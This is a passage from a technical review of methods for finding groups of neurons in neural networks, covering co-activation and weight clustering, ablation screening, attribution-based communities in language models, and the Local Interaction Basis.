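Replacing the group's activations with their averages, as Watanabe and colleagues did, avoids this error. But an average can be unnatural too, since a unit whose activation is always either 0 or 10 could average 5, a value it never takes. Activation patching instead uses real values from another image, although their combination with the rest of the layer may still be unnatural. Filan cites work by Chan and colleagues (2022) as an alternative way of removing neurons.

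Random controls only partly correct for unnatural states. They match the cluster's size and layer but not the activity of its units, and removing a cluster of highly active units will disturb the next layer more than removing a random group.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of damage. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and removing a group lowers the cat score to 5.5. The label doesn't change, so the group's measured importance on this image is zero. But if these are the only two classes, the probability the network assigns to "cat" has fallen from 95% to 62%, which would show up as a change in loss.

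The result also depends on the test images. Removing a group that the network needs for only five of 10,000 test images can lower accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the group will seem to do nothing.

### Grouping by weights instead

A weight graph includes neurons' connections to later layers, which correlations leave out, so clustering by weights might avoid inert groups. Filan and colleagues clustered neurons by weights in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*.

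Filan's thesis, which includes that work, reports that all six ImageNet models tested, including ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were easier to divide into clusters than copies with shuffled weights. Fully connected image classifiers were too, when trained without a penalty on the weights. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed the same test only when the researchers used both dropout and pruning, which removes many of the weights. Filan notes that these results alone do not show that the clusters have any functional relevance.

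Clustering a weight graph can produce groups of neurons that have no effect on the network's output, because the graph ignores the direction of connections. Units with strong connections from a few earlier units and none to later units are still well connected to their sources, and they are easier to separate from the rest of the network because the algorithm has no outgoing connections to cut. Rescaling a rectifier unit's input and output weights so that the changes cancel can also alter the graph without altering the network's function. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be easier to cluster, they had to reset the size of each unit's input weights after every step, because training could otherwise have improved the clustering score through such rescaling.

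In the removal tests, weight clusters did better than correlation clusters in some networks and worse in others. These are the importance effects for clusters built from the whole network:

| Network | Weight clusters | Correlation clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.123 | 0.883 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.837 | 1.078 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.205 | 1.129 |
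| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.926 | 0.979 |

Hod and colleagues were surprised to find that no method was clearly better. They had expected the weight-based method to do worse because it uses no information about activity.

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman studied how wiring relates to function in a network whose correct division they knew in advance. They built two recurrent sub-networks of 100 units, gave each a different handwritten digit, and controlled how many connections ran between them. The task was to report one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit and pass on only whether that digit was odd or even.

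They measured specialisation in three ways: retraining a narrow output stage to see which digit each half could identify, searching for the weights needed to recognise each digit, and calculating correlations between a half's activity on different inputs. For two equal halves, the modularity score Q can be at most 0.5. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which meant keeping fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves. On the other, it rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could have almost no specialisation, even though its wiring looked strongly modular.

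The network was tiny and the task artificial, so these thresholds probably don't carry over to image classifiers. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer that parts of a network have separate functions just because its weights divide cleanly.

### Training networks to have separable groups

If ordinary networks don't divide cleanly, one could train them so that they do. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, first measured how separate the groups in ordinary networks are. They took the weights between two layers and divided the units on both sides into k groups. Their score is

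C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

C is 1 if no connections run between groups, and about 1/k if k equal groups bear no relation to the weights.

Spectral clustering found little separation. In a CIFAR-10 classifier divided into two groups, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. In the language model Pythia-70m, C was 0.60 for two groups and 0.24 for four, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. These results are consistent with Filan's, because a network can be easier to divide than its shuffled copies and still have many connections between its groups.

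Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewarded a high C. Starting from spectral clusters gave no lasting advantage, so they divided the units by position into equal groups, usually four. After two more epochs of training, C in Pythia-70m with four groups rose to 0.97. A one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind language models, learned an addition task perfectly with completely separate groups.

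The main gain was smaller circuits, which leave a researcher less to examine when tracing how the network recognises a ship, for example. A circuit is the part of a network that remains after one removes every connection not needed for a given answer. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in the separable one. The penalty applied directly to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections alone cannot explain the difference. Training seems to have reorganised the rest of the network too.

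However, the groups did not become more specialised. Golechha and colleagues tested this by turning off one group at a time, and then all the groups except one. In the separable CIFAR-10 network, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups in the ordinary network also specialised by class, so the specialisation can't be attributed to the extra training. In Gemma, a language model trained further on chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation by topic with or without the penalty, and the separable version gave worse answers. Their GPT-2 result is hard to use because the main text and the appendix give opposite interpretations of the same chart.

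A group of neurons can be separable without being relevant. The score C counts the connections between groups in one set of weights, so a group can be perfectly separate even if its output has no effect on the next layer. Training of this kind would make it easier to study a group in isolation, but researchers would still have to check that the group has an effect.

### Screening clusters before interpreting them

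The simplest fix for inert groups is to make this check routine. A researcher clusters the units as usual, removes each group in turn, compares the damage with that from removing matched random groups, and interprets only the groups that pass. This requires no change to the clustering method and no retraining of the network. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups that deserve closer study.

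Nineteen controls were enough to compare whole networks but are too few to judge individual groups. A group of random units will do more damage than all 19 about once in 20 tries, so about five in 100 such groups would pass by luck. With 999 controls per group, the expected number falls to 0.1. Measuring loss instead of accuracy would catch smaller effects, and replacing activations with averages or with values from other images would avoid some unnatural states. Matching the controls for variance as well as size would make the comparison fairer.

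Removing a cluster also needs to do enough damage in absolute terms to show that later layers use it. The comparison with random groups only tests whether the clustering has found anything special. In a layer where removing random groups does almost nothing, removing a cluster could do more damage than removing any of them and still have a negligible effect. If the whole layer is important, a cluster still matters even if removing it does no more damage than removing a random group.

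A group that appears inert may instead be redundant. Golechha and colleagues used two tests that can help distinguish these cases, one that removes a group and one that turns off everything else. If two groups carry the same signal, removing either one does no harm, but the network may still work with only one of them left on. Removing a truly inert group also does no harm, but the network doesn't work with only that group on. Turning off everything else is a drastic change, however, so a group that fails this second test may still be useful in combination with others. Removing groups in pairs is less drastic, but 100 groups would mean testing 4,950 pairs.

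Testing groups this way takes a modest amount of computation for networks of this size. Testing 100 groups with 19 controls each takes 2,000 passes through the test set, or 20 million image evaluations for 10,000 images. With 999 controls each, it takes a billion evaluations, which would be a lot of computation for a large model. A researcher might therefore use a few controls for every group and add more only where the result is close.

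Hod and colleagues caution that important, coherent clusters may not correspond to functions people can understand, and that their method does not identify what a cluster does or how it relates to others. Their experiments show that the test can tell clusters apart, but not that those that pass are easier to explain.

Screening also doesn't change the boundaries between groups. In the six-unit example, it would reject the inert group {5,6}, but the other two groups would stay mixed and units 1 and 2 would stay separated. Correcting these errors requires changing the clustering algorithm's input, either by using a similarity measure that reflects effects on the output or by discarding unused activity before clustering.

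## Groups of neurons in language models: co-activation against attribution

Screening every cluster by removing it takes a lot of compute in a large language model, so the choice of candidate groups matters more. Several papers from 2026 propose groups of neurons, some starting from activations, as co-activation clustering does, and others from attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to a particular output.

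In these papers, the neurons are the hidden units of a model's feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. Each neuron has a fixed list of output weights. The model multiplies this list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to a running total for the token, which later layers use as input. A neuron with zero activation therefore adds nothing, which gives some reason to treat activation as a sign of importance.

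### Modules formed from activations

The best case for grouping neurons by activation comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. In three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, they grouped the neurons and a set of prompts at the same time, so that each module consists of some neurons and the prompts that activate them most.

For each neuron and prompt, they averaged the absolute activation over the prompt's tokens. They then standardised these averages so that every neuron had the same spread across prompts. The score of a division is

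L = ξ · B.

Here ξ is the average standardised activation over all neuron-prompt pairs that share a module. B is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. B prevents the method from producing one huge module and several tiny ones. Two modules of size 100 give a B of 100, but sizes of 199 and 1 give a B of about 2.

Their algorithm, IterD, starts from a simple clustering such as k-means. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, then does the same with each prompt, and repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt moves.

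Yu and colleagues used 8,400 prompts in seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, general knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. The algorithm did not use these labels. To test the modules, they described each prompt by its average activation in each module and trained a linear classifier to predict the category from these averages. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The results below are for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, with ten modules.

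| Method | Score L (millions) | Average activation within modules | Accuracy in predicting the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| IterD | 25.2 | 0.702 | 75.4% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 16.9 | 0.522 | 64.9% |
| k-means | 13.1 | 0.639 | 70.7% |
| Spectral clustering | 1.3 | 0.384 | 61.4% |

Spectral co-clustering and IterD divide neurons and prompts together, whereas the other two methods cluster only the neurons. IterD's lead in the first column is unsurprising, because it was the only method designed to maximise L. Its lead is smaller in the last column, which is a fairer comparison. A faster variant of k-means reached 73.4%, and in the smallest model spectral clustering came within about one percentage point of IterD (71.5% against 72.6%). Spectral clustering may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was probably one of the slower methods, which Yu and colleagues ran on 10,000 averages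 of similar neurons instead of on the neurons themselves.

The modules matched recognisable topics. Another language model read the prompts that activated each module most and suggested a label. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared whether the researchers asked for 10, 15 or 20 modules. With 20, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing, and algorithmic programming split into debugging and systems programming, among others. The modules were also concentrated in different layers. In the model with 3 billion parameters, the information retrieval module was mostly in the first few layers and the algorithmic programming module was mostly around layer 23.

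This is good evidence that different kinds of text activate different neurons in these models. Yu and colleagues report no ablations, however, so their results don't establish whether those neurons do different jobs. They explicitly assume that a neuron with a high activation has a significant impact on how the model processes a prompt.

The arithmetic of feedforward blocks supports only half of this assumption. An activation near zero means a small contribution, but a large activation can also have little effect if the neuron's output weights are tiny or later layers barely respond to what it adds. Standardising the activations also removes the information about which ones are near zero, so a neuron whose average activation varies between 0.0001 and 0.0002 counts as much as one that varies between 1 and 2.

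Predicting the category does not fill the gap either. Suppose a thousand neurons respond to Chinese characters and no later layer uses their output. They would still make an excellent module by the score L, and their average activation would help the classifier recognise translation prompts. Some of the second language model's suggested labels, such as "Short, Direct Queries" and "Non-English Language Content", describe the input more naturally than anything the model under study does with it. The word "decoupled" in the title also needs care, because the method guarantees that modules do not overlap by assigning every neuron to exactly one.

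### Groups tested by intervention

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, also formed groups from activations, but then intervened on the groups. They grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and recorded its latents on datasets covering 45 abilities. They discarded latents that were rarely active or responded to almost everything, then clustered the rest by how similarly they responded, with a small penalty for grouping latents from distant layers. This gave 270 clusters, which they call parcels.

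Suppressing the parcels linked most strongly to an ability reduced the probability of correct answers significantly more than suppressing unrelated parcels. However, Sun and colleagues had already used suppression and amplification, together with activations, to link parcels to abilities, so part of the difference may come from how they selected the parcels.

They also amplified each parcel to see whether the model's text moved towards the parcel's description. When they calculated the size of this effect, they left out examples in which the text had not changed, which are the ones most likely to expose an inert parcel. Amplification is also an imperfect test of relevance, because adding a strong signal can change the output even if the model doesn't use that signal at its normal strength. So some of the parcels clearly have effects, but the experiments don't show how many of the 270 have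 none.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did not use activations alone to choose neurons. They took 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". Their score for a neuron is

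attribution = (activation on the first prompt − activation on the second) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how much the model's preference between the two answers changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. Many neurons may distinguish "key" from "keys" without affecting the choice of verb, and Han and colleagues include the gradient to filter these out.

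The set for each task was the top 0.1% of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. The overlap of two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. Across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, the overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 12.9% share about 23% of their neurons, so even tasks in the same domain relied mostly on different neurons.

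The ablations separated the domains more clearly. Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's neurons while the model worked on another task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. This is a more demanding comparison than one with random neurons, because the neurons from other domains were also important.

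People chose the tasks and domains, though, and the researchers clustered the tasks, rather than the neurons, by overlap. The experiment is evidence that attribution selects neurons that matter, but it is not a method for discovering unknown groups. It also didn't test sets chosen by activation, so it can't show that those would have done worse.

### How well activity predicts effect

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) directly compares neuron rankings that use attribution with rankings that don't. It tests each ranking by removing the lowest-ranked neurons first, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. With 30% of neurons removed, Gemma 3 12B averaged 50% accuracy on benchmarks under the best attribution-based ranking, but about 28%, close to random guessing, under rankings that did not use attribution. Ranking by average activation gave nearly the same order however much data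 was used, yet removing its lowest-ranked neurons severely damaged the model. The stability of a ranking or cluster therefore doesn't show that it reflects which neurons are important.

A better statistic of the activations would not separate relevant neurons from correlated but irrelevant ones, since it would still leave out the later layers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that adding the model's recorded outputs is not enough in general either. In their simplest example, two activations always have the same value, and the output equals the second. Regressing the output on the first activation gives a slope of 1, which suggests that raising it by one would raise the output by one, but raising it alone would not change the output. A model whose output equalled the first activation would produce the same records.

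The general proof likewise adds a term to an arbitrary output function. The term is zero for every pattern of activations in the data but grows along a direction in which the data never vary. Adding it leaves the correlations and every other statistic of the data unchanged, but the effect of an intervention along that direction can now take any value. Gradients avoid this problem because they are computed from the network itself rather than inferred from the data.

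Guo and colleagues set single sparse autoencoder latents to zero in four models and compared the results with predictions based on gradients and on regression. Among latents that had any effect, the gradient predictions had the right sign in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the regression predictions in 17 to 35%. The regression scored below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It used only the final token, so it predicted zero for latents that were active only on earlier ones.

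The researchers also used each method to choose up to ten latents per task. For every model and task, the sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects on new prompts than the sets chosen by correlation. Attribution's advantage over a more elaborate activation-based method was less consistent, and that method did better in one of the four models. The effects predicted from gradients were usually far off when the researchers amplified latents to five times their highest normal activation.

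Activity can still be a useful guide when the task is known. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected latents in Gemma 2 that were active on at least 90% of the prompts for a task, across many wordings. One task was to copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a random sequence, and another was to follow a made-up rule. They compared removing these latents with removing the same number of others that were active about as often and as strongly.

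Removing the selected latents reduced accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder. The gap was smallest in a copying test, where accuracy fell from 100% to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls. It was largest in a task where certain words in the prompt called for a particular label as the answer, with accuracy falling to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the controls.

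This is the best evidence here that recurring activity can help identify important components. The prompts varied in almost everything except the operation the model had to perform, which would exclude most latents driven by particular words. Co-activation clustering has no such safeguard, because it uses whatever correlations the dataset contains.

Hoang and colleagues also found that removing the same latent seldom changed the output in the same way in different contexts. The effects varied especially widely for latents that copy words, as one might expect, since the word to be copied changes. When grouping latents by effect, averaging each latent's effects over a dataset before comparing it with others could therefore cancel much of what it does. The Jacobian-based measures of Lange and colleagues share this weakness. Scoring each prompt separately avoids it.

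### Grouping neurons by shared attribution

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) combined prompt-by-prompt attribution with clustering in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They applied this method to Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open 8-billion-parameter model, using ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, co-wrote the essay arguing that methods based only on activations may be doomed.

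The first step scores every neuron on every prompt. Let h be the neuron's activation at the last token and p the probability of the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The attribution is

a = | h · ∂log p/∂h |.

A neuron's attribution score is its activation h times the gradient of log p with respect to h. It estimates how much log p would change if h were zero. If h is 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is 1. A neuron scores zero if it is inactive or if the prediction doesn't depend on it, so units 3 to 6 in the six-unit example would all score zero.

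As a check, the researchers looked for neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average attribution in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

For each prompt, the study kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 of about 430,000 neurons. It left out the last two layers, where attribution was spread over more neurons. One drawback of taking five per layer is that five neurons enter the data even when hardly any in that layer matter for the prompt.

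The second step builds a graph. Two neurons have a strong edge if they are selected on the same prompt more often than expected from their individual frequencies. Suppose two neurons are each selected on one prompt in 1,000. By chance, they would appear together on about 10 of the ten million prompts, so 40 joint appearances would be about 9.5 standard deviations above expectation. Two neurons that are each selected on one prompt in ten would appear together about 100,000 times by chance, so 101,000 joint appearances would be only about 3 standard deviations above expectation. Shilov and colleagues kept edges of at least 8 standard deviations, which in this example keeps the first pair and drops the second. This correction for chance plays the same role as the null model in modularity.

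The third step divides the graph with the Leiden algorithm, which repeatedly moves nodes between groups and merges groups to improve a score. The score rises with the weight of the edges within a group and falls by a fixed amount for every pair of neurons in it. Raising this amount, called the resolution, produces smaller groups. No single resolution suited every mechanism, so the researchers used six and pooled the results. They removed 17 neurons they call "always on", which were selected on more than 20% of prompts. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities.

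The last step tests the communities on another ten million prompts. Each test sets neurons to zero at the last token and measures the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. The divergence is zero if the next-token probabilities do not change. If the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 82%.

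For a community to explain a prompt, three conditions must hold over some set of the layers it occupies:

- Removing the community's neurons in those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
- Removing all feedforward neurons in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the community and the always-on neurons changes it by at most 0.2.

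Without the second condition, the third would be too easy to meet. If a layer made no difference to a prediction, any group of neurons in it would appear sufficient. The tests also go further than the comparison with random groups in image classifiers, because they require a community to be sufficient by itself as well as to cause damage when removed.

### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community makes the model more likely to predict words that begin with a vowel after "an". The full community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues examined six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14, on 8,000 other prompts ending in "an".

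| Neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

Removing six random neurons hardly changed most predictions. Removing the six community neurons changed the continuation of "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, so keeping a tiny fraction of them was enough to preserve most predictions. Removing only the six community neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, perhaps because the remaining neurons promote other words when nothing counteracts them.

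Clustering by co-activation might have given a worse group here. The word "an" presumably activates many neurons that merely register it, and these would correlate with the six whether or not they affected the next word. Nobody has clustered this model's activations to check.

The six neurons are also largely interchangeable. The researchers tested all 64 combinations of keeping and removing them, on 100 prompts where the six had passed the tests. The divergence was 0.06 with all six, 4.56 with none, and 0.68 with only the neuron in layer 14. Yet removing any single neuron, including that one, made almost no difference. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20. Tests that remove one neuron at a time would therefore have missed all six, as they do with exact copies.

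By contrast, in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives a more general reason to test groups. It measures reliability by how well importance rankings from two halves of the data agree, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. The effect of removing a group also did not equal the sum of its members' separate effects. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, that sum was always negative, but the effect of removing the whole group was positive in 90% of cases.

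Shilov and colleagues begin by scoring single neurons, so this seems to be a problem for their method, but they do not rely on any one score. An edge between two neurons depends on how often both are selected on the same prompt, across millions of prompts, which should average out much of the noise. They also run the final tests on groups of neurons. Ranking neurons within each layer may also help with interchangeable neurons, because a neuron with a small score can still be among the five highest in its layer.

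### Coverage and the direct comparison

Communities in the whole collection explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the new prompts. Coverage fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve. Even communities of at most 16 neurons covered 6.7% of the prompts.

These figures measure partial explanations, so a prompt can count as covered even if most of the computation behind the prediction happens elsewhere. The behaviours were also mostly simple. In a sample that a language model classified, 42.3% of communities completed common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% made a particular word less likely. Grammar accounted for only 2.9% of communities but 15.3% of the covered prompts, because rules such as the one for "an" apply so often. Retrieval and computation, including arithmetic, accounted for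 2.9% of the covered prompts.

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues compare attribution with activation as a basis for grouping neurons. They repeated the procedure on one million prompts with eight ways of scoring neurons, keeping the clustering method and the three tests the same. They measured coverage on 852,263 common prompts, using up to 10,000 communities for each scoring method.

| How neurons were scored | Prompts covered |
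|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

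Every score that included a gradient did at least twice as well as every score that did not. The exact choice of gradient mattered much less. Gradients alone were clearly worse than the product, probably because they also pick out inactive neurons.

The row for activation times the size of the output weights bears on the assumption of Yu and colleagues. This product is the size of what a neuron adds to the running total, so it corrects for neurons with large activations and tiny output weights. Using it raised coverage by only 0.02 percentage points, so the size of a neuron's contribution seems to be a poor guide to its effect. The effect also depends on whether later layers respond to the direction of that contribution, and a gradient measures that response.

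### What the comparison tests

Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled communities by taking the best method's communities that explained at least one prompt and randomly exchanging neurons between them within each layer. Every neuron in a shuffled community was therefore still chosen by attribution and came from a community that had already passed the tests at least once. A single influential neuron, like the one in the copying community, may sometimes be enough for a shuffled community to pass.

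Grouping matters, because the same kind of neurons covered 9.94% of prompts in their original communities and 2.91% after shuffling. Selection also matters, because random groups of neurons chosen by attribution did slightly better than the communities the algorithm found among neurons chosen by activation.

Co-activation may still be a good way to group neurons once the right ones have been chosen, because the score in this experiment determined both which neurons entered the graph and which of them had edges. Separating the two effects would require selecting neurons by attribution, grouping them by the correlation of their activations, and applying the same tests. Shuffling the activation-based communities would also help, because without that control their 2.7% could reflect either good groups of mostly unimportant neurons or groups that are no better than chance.

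The activation-based runs also differ from ordinary co-activation clustering. They recorded only whether a neuron was among the five most active in its layer, whereas a correlation uses its activation on every input. A neuron that is moderately active on many prompts would rarely enter the graph, even if its activation varied consistently with that of others. The runs also used the Leiden algorithm instead of spectral clustering. The results are therefore strong evidence against choosing neurons by how active they are, but weaker evidence against spectral clustering of correlations.

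Coverage also doesn't measure how many groups are inert. A community can fail because removing it has no effect, or because its neurons depend on others in the same layer. An activation-based group that contained half of an important mechanism would fail the sufficiency test despite being relevant. Coverage counts prompts, so a few communities with common functions can contribute more than thousands with rare functions.

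The tests favour attribution to some extent because attribution, like the tests, concerns the prediction at the last token. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain that prediction, but the tests would be a poor way to judge Yu and colleagues' modules as descriptions of which neurons respond to programming or creative writing. Neurons that affect later tokens through attention could also fail these tests and still matter to the text the model goes on to write.

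### Correlated attributions

Grouping neurons by attribution removes one source of misleading clusters, because neurons with no effect on the output are left out of the graph. But neurons' attributions can still be correlated when the neurons don't share a mechanism.

The simplest reason a cluster might combine two mechanisms is the dataset. Suppose most of the French prompts are about wine. Neurons that handle French grammar and neurons that promote words about wine would then often have high attributions on the same prompts, and a clustering algorithm might group them together. Causal tests would not necessarily reveal the mistake, because removing the combined group would change the predictions and keeping only it might well preserve them. The problem resembles that of brightness in photographs, except that here every neuron in the group affects the predictions.

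Two neurons can also both get credit for the same effect because one acts through the other. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1, neuron B's activation is twice A's, and the output is three times B's. Activation times gradient gives B a score of 2 × 3 = 6. It also gives A a score of 1 × 6 = 6, because raising A by one raises the output by six. The scores add up to 12, although the output is only 6. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes this problem and the alternative, which is to stop gradients from passing through later feedforward blocks. A would then score zero, even though it affects the output. Both methods are biased, but the study's main result held under both.

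Grouping A and B is reasonable here because they belong to one mechanism. But one supplies a signal and the other passes it on, whereas the neurons for "an" partly substitute for one another. Edge strength does not distinguish between these arrangements. Because Shilov and colleagues use absolute values, it also does not distinguish a neuron that supports the predicted token from one that opposes it.

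Attribution is also an approximation. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which reviews such methods, notes that gradients can be unreliable estimates of causal effects. Researchers usually accept this to save compute, since exact interventions need a separate run of the model for every component (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026). Attribution scores all the neurons at once, so it suits proposing groups that researchers then test directly.

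The clustering itself restricts each neuron to one community at each resolution, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but a neuron that belongs in two communities will still often be missing from one of them. Shilov and colleagues also found that the results were sensitive to the prompts used to build the graph.

Removing different subsets of a community can show how its members work together, as it did for the neurons after "an". This is practical only for small groups, because six neurons have 64 subsets but 20 have more than a million. The largest communities have 128 neurons.

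## Discarding directions with no downstream effect before looking for groups

Attribution can filter out neurons that have no effect on the output, but irrelevant activity doesn't always sit in neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons carry two unrelated signals, s and t, as

h_1 = s + t and h_2 = s − t,

and the next layer computes y = h_1 + h_2. The t terms cancel, so y = 2s. Removing either neuron changes y, so both seem relevant. But if s has variance 1 and t has variance 9, the neurons correlate at −0.8, mainly because of a signal that the next layer ignores.

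No choice of neurons separates s from t, but the directions h_1 + h_2 and h_1 − h_2 do, because the first contains only s and the second contains only t. One could therefore describe a layer by directions instead of neurons, discard the directions that later layers don't use, and look for groups among the rest.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried discarding directions with no downstream effect before looking for groups. A basis is a set of directions that together can describe any pattern of activity in a layer. The researchers assumed that a layer has no more features than neurons, so that each feature could have its own direction.

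### From principal components to a graph of effects

The method starts from principal component analysis, which was also the baseline they compared it with.

1. Choose several layers, record their activations over a dataset and subtract the averages. Find each layer's principal components and drop those with almost no variance.
2. Divide the activity along each remaining component by its standard deviation, so that every component has variance 1.
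3. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's directions with respect to these rescaled components. Stack the Jacobians into one tall matrix and find its right singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the next layer responds to changes along it.
4. Drop the directions with singular values close to zero.
5. Multiply the activity along each remaining direction by its singular value, so that influential directions get larger numbers.
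6. Estimate how much each direction contributes to each direction in the next layer, and use these estimates as the edges of a graph.
7. Divide the graph into modules with the Leiden algorithm.

Step 3 requires the next layer's directions, so the procedure works backwards from the last layer, where it uses plain principal components. As a result, it also discards any direction that influences only discarded directions.

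The singular vectors are the eigenvectors of

M = (1/K) · Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x), summing over the K inputs,

where J(x) is the Jacobian for input x. Apart from the absolute values, this is the output sensitivity of Lange and colleagues, with rescaled directions in place of neurons and the next layer in place of the output scores. Rescaling makes each derivative the effect of a typical change in activity, so a singular value reflects both how much a direction varies and how much the next layer responds to it.

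For example, we can add a silent third neuron with a readout weight of 1 to the two above, so the output is y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3. The third neuron's output sensitivity wrongly makes it look important. The calculation below scales each direction to length 1.

| Direction | Variance | Change in y per standard deviation | Principal component analysis | Local Interaction Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_1 − h_2, which carries t | 18 | 0 | Keeps it and ranks it first | Drops it at step 4 |
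| h_1 + h_2, which carries s | 2 | 2 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| h_3 | 0 | none | Drops it | Drops it at step 1 |

Principal component analysis attributes 90% of the variance to the signal that the next layer does not use. The Local Interaction Basis keeps only the direction that carries s, and after step 5 the activity along that direction differs from y only in its average.

In the six-unit example, all six principal components have a variance of at least 0.1, so dropping components with near-zero variance removes nothing. The Local Interaction Basis keeps one direction, with activity equal to h_1 + h_2. This removes the inert group and the unused partners of units 1 and 2, but it leaves nothing to cluster within the layer. The modules in step 7 are groups of directions in successive layers that strongly influence one another, rather than groups of neurons that respond alike.

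The edges in step 6 come from integrated gradients. Write f_j for the activity along direction j, and F_i for the function that computes direction i of the next layer. The contribution of j to i on input x is

A_ij(x) = f_j(x) · ∫ (∂F_i/∂z_j) dα, with α running from 0 to 1,

where the gradient is taken at z = αf(x). The formula multiplies the activity by its average gradient along a straight path from zero to the layer's actual activity. This helps when a function levels off. In the earlier example of σ(8h), where the gradient at h = 1 is close to zero, integrated gradients give the true effect of 0.5, because the path includes the steep part of the curve.

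An edge is the root mean square of these contributions over the dataset. Squaring them prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. Before clustering, Bushnaq and colleagues divided each edge by the smallest edge the network needed to keep its accuracy, then took the logarithm.

### Results in small networks and GPT-2

The first test used small transformers that add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks usually represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so one can identify what a direction represents. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five copies from different random starting points, and all learned the task perfectly.

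Just before the output weights, many principal components had no effect on the output, but the new basis avoided this problem. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as a somewhat trivial success, since one could run principal component analysis after the output weights instead. The layer between attention and the feedforward block is a more interesting case, where the network seems to carry information it no longer uses. Among the first 25 directions there in each network, they found about 14 irrelevant principal components in total, compared with 3 irrelevant directions in the new basis.

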